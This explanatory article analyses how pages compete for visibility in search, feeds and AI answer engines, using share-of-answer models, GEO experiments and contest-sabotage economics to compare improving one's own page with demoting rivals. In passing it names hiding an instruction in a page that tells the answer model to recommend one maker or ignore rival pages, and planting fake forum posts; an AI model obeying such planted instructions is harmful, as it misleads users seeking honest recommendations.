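# How generated content competes for ranking in search, feeds and AI answers, and whether it pays to demote rivals

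## How search engines, feeds and AI answers choose among competing texts

Search engines, social media feeds and AI answer engines all select the little text a person will see from far more than anyone could read. Writers and companies compete to be selected because it brings them readers, customers and income. Language models now write or tune much of the competing text, and they increasingly do the selecting too. An answer engine, such as ChatGPT's search function or the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results, retrieves web pages and has a language model write one answer from them, usually with citations. A competitor can try to win by improving its own text or by demoting a rival's, and it is not obvious which helps more.

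### One question inside an answer engine

Suppose someone types "which camera should I buy?" Two imaginary camera makers, Alder and Birch, both want to do well in the results, as do a dozen review sites, shops and forums.

The engine first determines whether to search the web. If it doesn't, the model answers from what it learned in training, and nothing Alder published last week can affect the answer. If it does, it rarely searches for the question exactly as the user typed it. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, looks at the first results and may then send narrower queries. It may also use information it has stored about the user. A question from someone who once mentioned hiking could become "light weather-sealed camera 2026", and Alder and Birch would then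 be competing over a phrase neither of them saw. Google sends out several related queries at once, which it calls query fan-out. In its example, a question about a lawn full of weeds also produces searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals".

For each query, the engine retrieves a ranked set of candidate pages. Google uses its ordinary search ranking for this step, so a page it has not indexed cannot appear in its AI answer. The engine then fetches the candidates, strips out menus and code, and places the remaining text in the model's context, the text the model can read as it writes. Space in the context is limited. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), the paper that gave the field its name, introduced a test engine that passed only the top five Google results to the model. The model writes a single answer from those pages and attaches citations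 to its sentences.

A page can drop out at any of these points. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, found that 43% of the topically relevant pages in their experiments received no citation. To find out why, they had a language model compare 949 pairs of pages that an engine had retrieved for the same query, one cited and one not. In 23.6% of the pairs, the engine could not properly read the uncited page, for instance because a script hid the text. In 65.5%, the page lacked the information the query called for. Poor presentation accounted for only 5.4%, which suggests that restyling a website for AI would fix few of these failures.

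AI answers sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes a 2023 audit of four early answer engines in which only 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Engines have changed a great deal since then, but one could still link to Alder's page for a fact it took from Birch's.

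### Ranked lists and feeds

The older result page is easier to describe. It is a list, and what is scarce is a place near the top. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Overviews Benefit Search Engines?*, use a standard model of it in which a user clicks a page only after looking at it and liking what they see. If $p_j$ is the chance that a user looks at position $j$, and $x_i$ the chance that page $i$ appeals to someone who looks, the chance of a click is

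$$x_i \, p_j .$$

Suppose 80% of users look at the first position and only 20% at the fifth, and half of those who notice Alder's page like it enough to click. The same page then gets 40 clicks per hundred searches in first place and 10 in fifth. An AI Overview changes $p_j$, the share of users who look at each position, because it takes up screen space and attention above the list. A page cited in the overview regains some of that attention.

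A feed ranks posts without a query. When the user opens an app, the platform gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and often from strangers too. For each post, a model predicts how likely this user is to like it, reply, share it or keep watching. The platform combines these predictions into a score, commonly a weighted sum, and shows the highest-scoring posts first. Posts compete for limited screen space and the user's limited time, so Alder's careful video about lenses competes with a clip of someone dropping a Birch camera into a lake, and with posts about football and weddings. The video's usefulness to people choosing a camera affects its score only to the extent that it affects what they do in the app. The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets and found that social media and video networks have become the most widely used way of getting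 news, ahead of television and news organisations' own sites.

An answer engine shows fewer texts than a search engine or a feed. A user can scroll down to the eighth search result or the fortieth post, but an answer to the camera question may name two or three cameras and cite a handful of pages, with no second page to turn to.

### How many people use AI answers, and what happens to clicks

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May and that AI Mode, Google's conversational search, had over 1 billion. Google has since combined the two. Its separate Gemini app had reached one billion users by October, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

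The best evidence on clicks comes from a randomised experiment. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the United States who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For some of them, the extension silently removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. On the roughly 42% of queries for which Google produced an overview, people who saw it clicked 0.38 ordinary results per search, about 38% fewer than the 0.61 clicked by people whose extension hid it. According to the trade publication PPC Land, a June revision of the paper puts the fall at 39.8% and the rise in searches without any click at 34.5%. Clicks on advertisements and people's satisfaction with their searches did not change. The losses were largest for the top three results.

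The researchers recruited desktop Chrome users through a paid survey platform, so the study doesn't cover phones. Two weeks is also too short to show whether people gradually search more because the answers are convenient. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) credited Google's AI features with additional queries and said they send billions of clicks to websites every week. That may well be true, but the total doesn't show whether websites receive more clicks than they would have without the overviews. Agarwal and Sen compared searching with and without the overviews and found no difference in how often people searched.

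Chatbots send even fewer readers to the original sources, at least for news. In the Reuters Institute's survey, the share of people who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10%, and 42% of those users say they always or often click through to the original source, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The Decoder reports that 4% of all respondents in 27 markets often click through from a chatbot, compared with 19% for search engines. These figures are consistent, since 42% of 10% is about 4%. The low total therefore reflects how few people get news from chatbots at least as much as any reluctance to click.

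For a publisher that depends on visits, this makes each remaining place more valuable and harder to get. But Alder sells cameras, so an answer that recommends its model may be worth a good deal even if nobody clicks.

### Measuring visibility

Visibility is how much of an answer, result list or feed a source gets. A source's position measures this almost fully in a ranked list, but there are several competing measures for written answers, and they can give different results.

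Citation rate is the share of answers that cite a page at all. Tian and colleagues prefer it because a page without a citation has no link for anyone to follow. Citation position records how early in the answer the link comes. Share of words goes further and asks how much of the answer rests on the source. Aggarwal and colleagues define it as

$$\text{share}(c) = \frac{\text{words in sentences that cite } c}{\text{words in the whole answer}},$$

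and where a sentence cites several sources, they split its words equally among them. A second version multiplies the words of each sentence by $e^{-\text{pos}/n}$, where pos is the sentence's place in an answer of $n$ sentences, so that early sentences count for more.

An AI answer about cameras might have four sentences of 25 words each. The first cites Alder's page, the second cites both Alder's and Birch's, the third cites only Birch's, and the fourth cites a shop. If the words of the second sentence are split equally, Alder and Birch each have 37.5% of the words and the shop has 25%. With the position weights, rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%, Alder has 48.6%, Birch 34.9% and the shop 16.5%. Alder now leads Birch only because its citations come earlier. The weights are based on the plausible assumption that readers pay most attention to the beginning, but Aggarwal and colleagues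 did not test this on readers.

Recommendation rate is the share of answers that recommend a given product. This is the measure a camera maker cares about, and it can differ from all the others. For example, an answer may cite Alder's page for its table of sensor sizes and then advise the user to buy a Birch. In *Beyond Keywords*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to measure this kind of influence by having a language model grade answers on six scales, including whether the answer preserves the source's meaning and how far the source dominates the answer. These grades cover more than word counts do, but they depend on how well one model can assess another model's text.

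All of these measurements need to be repeated, because the cited sources change from day to day. Martinez describes a 45-day study of four engines that compared the sources cited on one day with those cited on the next. The overlap (sources common to both days, divided by all the sources that appeared on either) was about 0.34 to 0.42, and repeats within 24 hours agreed no better. If a company asks a chatbot a question once and isn't cited, that is weak evidence that the chatbot usually leaves it out.

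### Reading rivals side by side

Places are scarce in all three systems, so one page's gain tends to be another's loss in all of them. What sets the answer engine apart is how it arrives at a judgement. A classic search ranker largely scores pages one by one. Write $q$ for the query and $d_i$ for page $i$, and its score is roughly

$$s_i = f(q, d_i).$$

Alder can overtake Birch by rewriting its own page, but Birch's score stays the same. This is a simplification, since a page's score has long depended on more than its text, including links from other websites. Still, the ranker does not use what Alder writes on its own page to score Birch's product page.

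A language model can. Its context holds the retrieved pages together, and the treatment of each depends on all of them:

$$v_i = F_i(q, d_1, d_2, \dots, d_k).$$

If Alder's page includes a comparison table that lists the Birch as overheating after twenty minutes of video, the model processes that claim alongside Birch's own description. It may repeat the claim, hedge its praise of the Birch or leave the Birch out. A rival's text can also do harm without making any accusation, because once one page gives every specification clearly, the model is less likely to cite a second page that repeats them.

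The effect of joint reading is harder to establish in practice than the architecture suggests. Tian and colleagues come close with their pairs of cited and uncited pages. In 5.5% of the pairs, they found no fault in the uncited page and attributed its omission to the engine, which might have cut the text short or preferred a better-known source with the same facts. Some pages stayed uncited whatever the researchers changed, which they attributed to dominant competitors. But a ranker that scored pages separately would also leave out good pages if it had only a few places to fill. To isolate the effect of joint reading, an experimenter has to hold one page fixed, change only its rival's text and check whether the model treats the fixed page differently.

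### Four terms for the competition

Search engine optimization (SEO) means changing a page or its links so that it ranks higher in search results. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means changing content so that answer engines cite, mention or recommend it more. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced GEO, arguing that SEO methods do not carry over directly to answer engines. Google, which has an interest in discouraging people from gaming its systems, tells website owners that SEO still works and that they can ignore most "hacks" sold as GEO. The two positions are partly compatible, because ordinary ranking decides which pages reach the model and GEO mostly concerns what happens after that. As Martinez points out, GEO experiments mostly start from a page that is already in the model's context, so they are weak evidence that GEO helps a page get retrieved.

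Neither label separates honest work from tricks, or help for oneself from harm to others. Four further terms do.

- **Improvement** raises one's own visibility by making one's content more useful or accurate. Alder measures its camera's battery life in the cold and publishes the results with the method.
- **Self-promotion** raises one's own score without making the content better for its readers. Alder rewrites the old page in a more authoritative tone, or hides an instruction in it telling the model to recommend Alder.
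- **Displacement** is a rival's loss of visibility that follows only because another source's score rose. The battery figures earn Alder the opening sentence of the answer, and Birch slides to the third.
- **Demotion** is an act that lowers a rival's own score, reputation or availability. Alder's marketing agency plants forum posts about failing Birch shutters, or files a false copyright complaint to get Birch's page removed from the search index.

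Honestly improving a text can displace its rivals as a side effect. Demoting a rival can also be honest. For example, a reviewer who truthfully reports that the Birch overheats lowers its score and helps the buyer.

Displacement and demotion can look identical to Birch, because both shrink its share of the answer. One way to tell them apart is to remove Alder's page from the context and rerun the query. If Birch recovers, Alder had displaced it. If Birch stays down, something has damaged Birch itself, such as the planted posts on other sites. The test fails when the attack is on Alder's own page, such as in the comparison table, because removing the page also removes the attack. In that case, one has to delete only the lines about Birch.

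Under the share-of-words formula, Alder can gain by demoting Birch as well as by improving its own content, because its share rises if the answer devotes more words to Alder or fewer to Birch. The formula treats the two strategies the same, but they differ in cost, risk and how the gains spread among competitors. The question is whether, given these differences, competition for attention rewards lowering a rival's content more than improving one's own.

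## When lowering a rival pays more than improving one's own text

A small model makes it possible to compare the two strategies in numbers. Suppose an answer engine has read all the pages in its context and gives page $i$ an overall score $v_i$. The page's share of the answer, now written $s_i$, is

$$s_i = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}} .$$

The share can represent a share of words or the chance that the engine recommends a product. A page with score $v_i$ has weight $e^{v_i}$, and its share is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Adding about 0.69 to a score doubles the weight, and subtracting about 0.69 halves it. The formula is an assumption, and a real engine will not follow it closely. But economists use the same form to study contests, and it is simple enough to work out by hand.

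### What each strategy gains

If a page raises its own score by a small amount $d$, its share grows by

$$s_i(1-s_i)\,d .$$

If it lowers the score of one rival $j$ by the same amount, its share grows by

$$s_i s_j\, d .$$

Raising one's own score therefore gains $(1-s_i)/s_j$ times as much share as lowering the rival's score by the same amount. The numerator is the combined share of all the rivals, so it is never smaller than the share of one of them. In this model, an attack on a single rival never gains more than an equal rise in one's own score. With two contenders, the gains are the same. With $n$ equal contenders, raising one's own score gains $n-1$ times as much, because it takes share from every rival, while some of the share freed by an attack goes to the other rivals.

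An act that lowers every rival by $d$ gains exactly as much as raising oneself by $d$, since only the differences between scores matter.

Suppose Alder and Birch compete with two more imaginary camera makers, Cedar and Elm, and each has 25% of the answer. If Alder doubles its own weight, its share rises to 2/5, or 40%. If it halves Birch's weight instead, its share rises to 1/3.5, or 28.6%. Cedar and Elm also rise to 28.6% without changing anything, so Alder gains only a third of the 10.7 percentage points that Birch loses. Even if Alder got Birch's page removed, its share would reach only 33.3%.

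The table gives the share that one page reaches in this and four other situations.

| Competitors | Starting share | Doubles its own weight | Halves one rival's weight | Halves every rival's weight | Removes one rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal pages | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Four equal pages | 25% | 40% | 28.6% | 40% | 33.3% |
| Ten equal pages | 10% | 18.2% | 10.5% | 18.2% | 11.1% |
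| A small page facing a leader (weights 7, 1, 1, 1; the leader is the target) | 10% | 18.2% | 15.4% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Four equal pages and a "no recommendation" option of weight 1 | 20% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 28.6% | 25% |

A page with 10% of the answer gains the same from doubling its weight whether it faces nine equal rivals or a leader with 70%. But halving the weight of one equal rival gains it half a point, while halving the leader's gains it 5.4 points. Removing the leader would raise the small page to 33.3%. To reach that share by improving its own text, it would have to multiply its weight by 4.5, which may be impossible for a camera page that is already accurate and complete. The leader has much less to gain from demoting a rival. Halving one small rival's weight takes it from 70% to 73.7%, while doubling its own takes it to 82.4%.

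### Cost, reach and risk

Equal changes in score rarely cost the same. If raising one's own score by one unit costs $a$ and lowering a rival's by one unit costs $b$, the attack is the better buy when

$$\frac{b}{a} < \frac{s_j}{1-s_i} .$$

With four equal pages, attacking a rival pays more than improving one's own page only if the attack costs less than a third as much as an improvement of the same size. With ten equal pages, it has to cost less than a ninth as much. For the small page facing the leader, an attack only has to be about 22% cheaper than an improvement.

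Attacks may well be that easy. Measuring battery life in the cold takes staff, cameras and a freezer, while a false forum post about Birch's shutters takes ten minutes. But Alder can also promote itself with little effort, for instance with a hidden instruction to the model. To a competitor with no scruples, the false post isn't obviously easier than the hidden instruction, so the ease of attacks is more a reason to expect dishonesty than to expect attacks on rivals.

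Demotion is at a disadvantage only because it leaves some rivals alone, so the number of rivals it affects matters. The false forum post affects Birch and perhaps nobody else. An instruction that got the model to ignore every other camera page would lower all the rivals at once, and Alder would gain as much as from an equal rise in its own score. An improvement can also have a wide effect, since better battery figures may help Alder in answers about winter photography, travel and wildlife.

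The formula also spreads Birch's lost share over the others in proportion to their weights, which may be wrong. If Alder and Birch make the only two lightweight cameras, most people who give up on the Birch may turn to Alder. At most, Alder would collect all 10.7 points that Birch loses, which is three times as much as before but still less than the 15 points it would gain by doubling its own weight. Advertisers do single out one rival. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economics of harming competitors, mentions advertisements in which the soup brand Progresso pointed out that 95 of Campbell's soups contained monosodium glutamate. Campbell's soup sales in the United States fell by 4% to 5%. It isn't clear from this figure how many of the lost customers went to Progresso.

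An attack can also backfire. If the model treats Alder's comparison as unfair, or users see it that way, Alder's own weight may fall. With four equal pages, losing a sixth of its own weight would cancel Alder's gain from halving Birch's.

The risk of detection can also deter an attack. Suppose the platform removes any attacker it catches for as long as the attack would have lasted. Halving Birch's weight raises Alder from 25% to 28.6%, so a 12.5% chance of being caught cancels Alder's expected gain. If the removal lasts ten times as long, a 1.4% chance is enough. The small page facing a leader is harder to deter because it has only 10% to lose and could reach 15.4%. With the shorter removal, it gains on average until the chance of detection reaches 35%. These figures leave out lawsuits and damage to reputation, which would usually hurt an established company more than an anonymous website.

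Finally, the makers' combined share may not be fixed, because an engine may decline to recommend any camera or the user may close the window. The bottom row of the table includes this option. When Alder doubles its weight, it takes some of its new share from "no recommendation", and the four makers' combined share rises from 80% to 83.3%. When it halves all its rivals' weights, some of their lost share goes to "no recommendation" instead of Alder, and the combined share drops to 71.4%. Demoting every rival is therefore worse for Alder than doubling its own weight, though the two were equally good when the total was fixed. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that all the models in their survey assume a fixed total chance of winning, and that this need not hold in advertising or patent races. The theory they review may therefore make attacks look somewhat more attractive than they are when good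 content can draw in new readers.

### One winner, or a few places

Some answers name a single camera. If the engine always names the one with the highest score, a change has no effect unless it alters who comes first. Say Birch has 10 points, Alder 8 and Cedar 5. Alder wins if it adds just over 2 points to its own score or takes just over 2 from Birch's, so the two strategies are equally good however many weaker pages there are. Cedar needs just over 5 extra points of its own, but to win by demotion alone it would have to take just over 5 from Birch and just over 3 from Alder. The runner-up therefore has more reason to demote rivals than lower-ranked competitors do.

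Real engines give different answers to the same question, so a more realistic model adds random noise to each score and calculates how often each page comes first. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard choice, the share formula gives each page's exact chance of coming first. The table therefore also covers single recommendations, with each share read as a page's chance of being the one named. As the noise decreases, the contest gets closer to the example with 10, 8 and 5 points.

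When several places have equal value, the best target becomes the weakest page that holds one. Suppose an answer cites three pages, with scores of 10, 8 and 6, and Alder is just outside with 5. Alder can get in by lowering the third page's score by slightly more than 1 point, or by raising its own by the same amount. Lowering the leader enough would take more than 5 points for the same reward. Once Alder is cited, it gains nothing from harming the pages above it, though it may want to keep down whichever page is next in line. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe the extreme case, in which everyone except the last-placed contestant wins a prize. Contestants then prefer to sabotage the weakest, to make sure that somebody else finishes last.

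An answer engine combines both kinds of contest. If only five search results reach the model, as in Aggarwal and colleagues' test engine, the publisher of the sixth-ranked page has reason to attack the fifth. Among those five, the top page gets the largest share, so it is the most rewarding target.

### What economists found out about sabotage

Economists began to study this choice in the 1980s, mostly among employees competing for promotion. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, asked why companies often pay their staff more equally than differences in performance would suggest. He argued that a narrower pay gap reduces uncooperative behaviour when rewards depend on comparisons between workers. He defined sabotage as any costly action by which one worker reduces another's output.

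Write $x_{ij}$ for the amount of sabotage that contestant $i$ aims at $j$, $p_i$ for the chance that $i$ wins, $\Delta w$ for the difference between the winner's prize and the loser's, and $c_i$ for the cost. Contestant $i$ keeps adding sabotage until

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_{ij}}\,\Delta w = \frac{\partial c_i}{\partial x_{ij}} ,$$

that is, until the value of the extra chance of winning equals the extra cost. A smaller prize gap lowers the left-hand side, and the contestant stops sooner. The drawback is that the same condition governs honest work, so a smaller gap reduces that as well.

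Another remedy is to keep contestants apart. *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013), an overview for non-specialists, cites Lazear's observation that before its break-up, the telephone company AT&T usually chose its president from its subsidiaries. Rivals in the same head office seemed to undermine each other more than rivals in different subsidiaries did. Camera makers whose pages an engine places in the same context are more like the head-office rivals.

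Answer engines probably widen the prize gap, because a page left out of an answer gets no clicks from it, while a page in fifth place in search results still gets some. If they do, Lazear's reasoning predicts more improvement, more self-promotion and more demotion, but the size of the gap does not determine the mix of the three.

The number of competitors does affect the mix of improvement and sabotage. In *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, Konrad (2000) studied interest groups that can either lobby for their own project or damage a particular competitor's. Damaging one competitor also helps all the others, so Konrad called sabotage a "small number" phenomenon. Cedar and Elm each gained 3.6 points through the same effect, without doing anything themselves.

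This makes demotion a free-rider problem. Suppose attacking Birch costs as much as 5 points of share are worth. Alder, Cedar and Elm would gain 10.7 points in total but only 3.6 each, so none of them would attack alone. If the attack cost the equivalent of 2 points, any of them could profit from it, but each would rather wait for another to do it. They could get round the problem by sharing the cost or hiring the same marketing agency. Chowdhury and Gürtler report simulations by Amegashie in which contestants in large contests spend nothing on sabotage.

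Few experiments have tested how the number of contestants affects sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch varied the number in 2008 and found no effect. But Chowdhury and Gürtler explain that each act of sabotage in that experiment reduced the output of every opponent, so no bystanders shared the benefit. The result fits the share model, in which adding contestants discourages attacks on one rival but not attacks on all of them.

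It may also matter whether contestants know how many rivals they face. A publisher seldom knows how many other pages will be in the context with its own. Stäbler (2024), in *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty*, studied contests with sabotage in theory and in an experiment, and showed that overall performance, meaning effort minus the damage from sabotage, can be higher when contestants don't know the number of rivals.

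### Why the best contestants suffer most

In the share model, the gain from an attack is proportional to the target's share, so attacking a page with 70% of the answer gains seven times as much as attacking a page with 10%. Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, proved more generally that in contests with at least three players and one prize, destroying a unit of a rival's output helps most when that rival is the most likely to win. A player has to beat every rival to win the prize, and the strongest is the hardest to beat.

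When everyone reasons this way, contestants attack the leader most, and the chances of winning become more equal. In the simplest version of Münster's model, damage is proportional to the effort put into sabotage, and the burden on the saboteur depends only on the total amount. If every contestant sabotages every other to some extent, all have the same chance of winning, however much they differ in ability. The ablest may expect so much sabotage that they stay out, and a less able contestant then wins. A publisher, for example, could decide not to produce the careful comparison that would make it the leader.

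Münster assumes that the contestants know one another well enough to identify the strongest, which seems fair for search, where anyone can look up who ranks first. Münster's conclusion has exceptions. For example, Gürtler showed in 2008 that in a contest between teams, it can be best to attack the other team's weakest member.

Sabotage also reduces honest effort, as a model in *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests* (Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2004) shows. Three players first decide whether to make effort more expensive for each of their rivals, then choose how much effort to make. A player's chance of winning is its own effort divided by everyone's, which is the share formula with effort as the weight. If all three have the same costs, each wins a third of the time. If one of them makes a rival's effort 25% more expensive, the model's equations imply that the victim cuts its effort by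 36% and its chance of winning drops to 23.1%. The other two, including the one who did nothing to the victim, each raise their effort by 6.5% and win 38.5% of the time. Total effort falls by nearly 8%.

Contestants can put in less effort just because they expect to be sabotaged. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe experiments in which three people competed over several rounds and players sabotaged whoever was ahead at the start of the final round. Players expected this and worked less in the early rounds to avoid taking the lead.

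Demoting a rival harms readers if the rival got its score by improving its page, but it can help them if the rival got it by self-promotion. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the example of a politician who exposes an opponent's lies, which damages the opponent but informs voters and makes lying less attractive. Similarly, if Birch leads the answer only because it rewrote an empty page in an authoritative tone, a competitor who exposes the page helps readers.

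### Evidence from sport and the laboratory

People usually hide sabotage, so most of the evidence comes from sport, where referees record it, and from laboratory experiments. Amegashie describes a study by Balafoutas and colleagues of 1,422 fights at judo world championships before and after a rule change in 2009. The new rules allowed each fighter one unsporting defensive act without a penalty, and fighters then used such acts considerably more. Lower-ranked fighters used them more than higher-ranked ones, and mostly against higher-ranked opponents, as the theory predicts. The timing and the choice of targets both suggest that fighters weighed the penalty against the benefit, though the two championships may have differed in more than their rules.

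Brown and Chowdhury studied 9,646 British horse races from 2010. The records for that year contain 2,564 alleged cases of interference, such as one jockey forcing another off the racing line, and 847 guilty verdicts. Interference was substantially more common in handicap races, where better horses carry more weight to make the race more even. The share formula could explain this. Between two contenders, the gain from a small attack is proportional to $s_i(1-s_i)$, which is 0.25 when they are equal and 0.09 when one has 90% of the share. Closely matched rivals therefore have the most to gain from interference, but also from running faster.

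Garicano and Palacios-Huerta studied the effect of a larger prize in Spanish football. They found that after the league raised the reward for a win from two points to three, teams fielded more attackers and more defenders and committed more fouls.

Harbring and colleagues tested their own model with real players. In theory, everyone should have chosen the highest level of sabotage in every version of the game, but they didn't. Weaker players sabotaged stronger ones less when there were more strong players, perhaps because they had given up on winning. When players could find out who had sabotaged them, sabotage fell overall, though victims tended to retaliate. This matters on the web because a company can plant a review or forum post under a false name and mostly avoid the retaliation it would risk by attacking a rival openly.

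None of these contests involved text or language models, but the structure of the incentives carries over. The studies give fairly good evidence that people sabotage more when it costs less and when the prize is larger, and that they target whoever is ahead. The evidence is thinnest on the number of competitors, which matters most in the share model.

### Selfish harm and spite

So far Alder has harmed Birch to gain share. Biologists have also asked whether natural selection could favour an animal that harms itself in order to harm another more. W. D. Hamilton called this spite in 1970. Selection can favour it when success depends on how an animal does compared with others, as when a population has a fixed number of places in the next generation.

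Suppose selection compares an actor's payoff with the average payoff of the $n-1$ others. The actor pays a cost $c$ to reduce one rival's payoff by $h$. Its own payoff falls by $c$, and the average of the others falls by $h/(n-1)$, so the actor comes out ahead in the comparison when

$$h > c\,(n-1) .$$

If the same act harms each of the others by $h$, their average falls by the full $h$, and the condition is only $h > c$.

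Suppose four companies each earn 100, and one spends 2 to cost a rival 9. The attacker now has 98, while the other three have 91, 100 and 100, an average of 97. It is poorer than before but above the others' average. If the rival had lost only 5, that average would be 98.3 and the attacker would have fallen below it. The two bystanders do best, with 100 each, so spite also has a free-rider problem. In a population of 101, an attacker with a single victim would have to inflict a loss of more than 100 times its own spending to end up above the others' average.

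*Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) built this into evolutionary game theory. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, a rare newcomer with a different strategy cannot do better. The standard theory assumes an infinite population, in which harming one individual has no effect on the average. Schaffer showed that in a finite population, a player with a stable strategy acts both to raise its own payoff and to lower those of its competitors, and does so more in smaller populations.

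Hamilton had reached a similar result through genetics. In his rule, selection favours an act when $-C + RB > 0$, where $C$ is the cost to the actor, $B$ the benefit to the recipient and $R$ their genetic relatedness. A harmful act has a negative $B$, so selection can favour it when it is costly only if $R$ is also negative, that is, if the two are less alike than average. If one measures relatedness against the whole population of $N$, including the actor, everyone else has a relatedness of $-1/(N-1)$ to the actor. Substituting this into the rule gives the condition above, that the harm must exceed $N-1$ times the cost.

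Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, agree with this arithmetic but argue that "spite" is the wrong word for it. When an animal harms others at random in a small population, its own offspring face less competition, and this benefit grows with the fraction of the population that the animal makes up. The harm is selfish because the animal gains from it directly. They reworked an older model of animals that hold larger territories than they need, supposedly to spite their neighbours. The stable territory size is $1/(aN)$, where $N$ is the population size and $a$ measures how much extra territory harms its holder, so doubling the population halves the territory. The animals never hold the extra land at a net loss. Patel and colleagues conclude that true spite requires the actor to aim at individuals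 less related to it than those who benefit.

Whether a population counts as small depends on who competes with whom. *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004) pointed out that earlier models in which spite evolved had often implicitly assumed local competition. Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, tested this with bacteria and found that spiteful strains did better when competition was local than when it was global. Competition on the web can also be local, since an answer about cameras may draw on only five of the web's billions of pages.

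Rank can matter to companies in its own right, even though they have no genes to pass on. A marketing manager may get a bonus for overtaking Birch, and investors may move money to whichever maker is ahead. People can care about rank even when it doesn't affect their pay. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment by Charness and colleagues in which participants on a fixed wage sabotaged one another once they could see how they ranked.

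Caring about rank makes Alder willing to spend more on attacking Birch, but it does not make attacking better than improving its own text. Halving Birch's weight gains Alder 3.6 points, so a company interested only in its own share would pay up to the value of 3.6 points for it. The attack also lowers the average share of the other three by 1.2 points, so a company that wants to beat that average would pay up to 4.8, accepting a net loss if it pays more than 3.6. But when the total is fixed, the same reasoning raises the value of improving Alder's own text by the same factor, $n/(n-1)$, so the comparison between the two strategies does not change.

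The comparison between improvement and demotion changes when demotion can reduce the total share held by Alder and its rivals. With the "no recommendation" option in the answer, Alder gains 13.3 points by doubling its own weight and 8.6 by halving all its rivals' weights. Measured against the average of its rivals, the gains are 16.7 and 14.3 points. Improvement still gains more, but the difference is much smaller because share that the rivals lose to "no recommendation" now counts in Alder's favour, even though Alder doesn't receive it.

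## Rewriting a page so that AI answers cite it

Alder's obvious first move is to rewrite its own camera page. In GEO experiments, a language model usually does the rewriting. A researcher gives it an instruction such as "add relevant statistics" or "make the text easier to read", swaps the new page for the old one among the same rival pages, asks an engine the same question and compares the two answers. Automated systems repeat this many times and use each result to revise the instruction or the text. The rewriter can change the tone, the structure, the quotations and figures, or how closely the wording matches likely questions. It usually has to work without those questions, since Alder can't know what buyers will type.

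### Where the 40% figure comes from

GEO is best known for reporting a visibility gain of up to 40%. Aggarwal and colleagues tested nine rewriting instructions on 1,000 questions, most of them requests for information. For each question, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo five Google results, one of which they had picked at random and rewritten, and had it write an answer. They measured visibility mainly by the page's share of the words in the answer, weighted by position.

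Before rewriting, the chosen page had 19.3% of the answer on average, close to the fifth expected with five pages. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2%, polishing the prose to 24.7% and citing sources to 24.6%. Stuffing the page with words from the question, an old SEO trick, lowered its share to 17.7%. The 40% is the relative gain from quotations, the best method, and equals about eight percentage points. On Perplexity, a commercial answer engine, quotations raised the share from 24.1% to 29.1%, a relative gain of about a fifth. Martinez rejects the 40% as a general claim because it is the best result on one measure in one set-up.

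An eight-point gain would still be large. In the share model, a page's weight must increase by 56% for its share to rise from 19.3% to 27.2%. The same increase would take Alder from 25% to 34.2% against three equal rivals, slightly more than the 33.3% it would reach if Birch's page disappeared. If rewriting worked this well in general, Alder would have little reason to try to demote Birch's page.

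### The same methods, measured by citation order

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller gains. Its benchmark has more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents in six domains. Three involve recommending products (Amazon goods, video games and books), and three involve answering questions (general web questions, news and debates). For a product query, the model reads about ten descriptions and recommends the best five in order. GPT-4o mini rewrote the pages and wrote the answers, and the researchers repeated the test with Claude 3.5 Haiku writing the answers.

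They measured how far a page moved up in the order of citations:

$$\text{gain} = \text{rank before rewriting} - \text{rank after rewriting}.$$

If the model cites a page fourth before the rewrite and second after it, the gain is 2. The researchers tested the older methods and two of their own. One combined several edits, and the other, called LLM guidance, put a short structured summary at the top of the page.

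Of the 54 combinations of method and domain counted, only three showed a statistically significant gain. On average, the summary moved retail products up by 0.36 places and video games by 0.24, and the combined edit moved retail products up by 0.18. No method helped significantly in question answering, or in any domain with Haiku as the engine. In retail, the summary moved 26.2% of listings up and 12.8% down, and left 61% where they were.

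The researchers then put the unedited page first in the model's context. In retail, this raised the page 2.77 places, almost eight times the gain from the best rewrite. With Haiku, the gain was 1.61 places.

The table shows results from both experiments. The shares come from Aggarwal and colleagues, and the places gained come from Puerto and colleagues' test with GPT-4o mini.

| Change to the page | Share of the answer (19.3% before) | Places gained, web questions | Places gained, retail |
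|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | 27.2% | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Add statistics | 25.2% | −0.53 | −0.07 |
| Polish the prose | 24.7% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Cite sources | 24.6% | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Use technical terms | 22.7% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Simplify the language | 22.0% | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Sound authoritative | 21.3% | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Put a summary on top | not tested | 0.10 | 0.36 |
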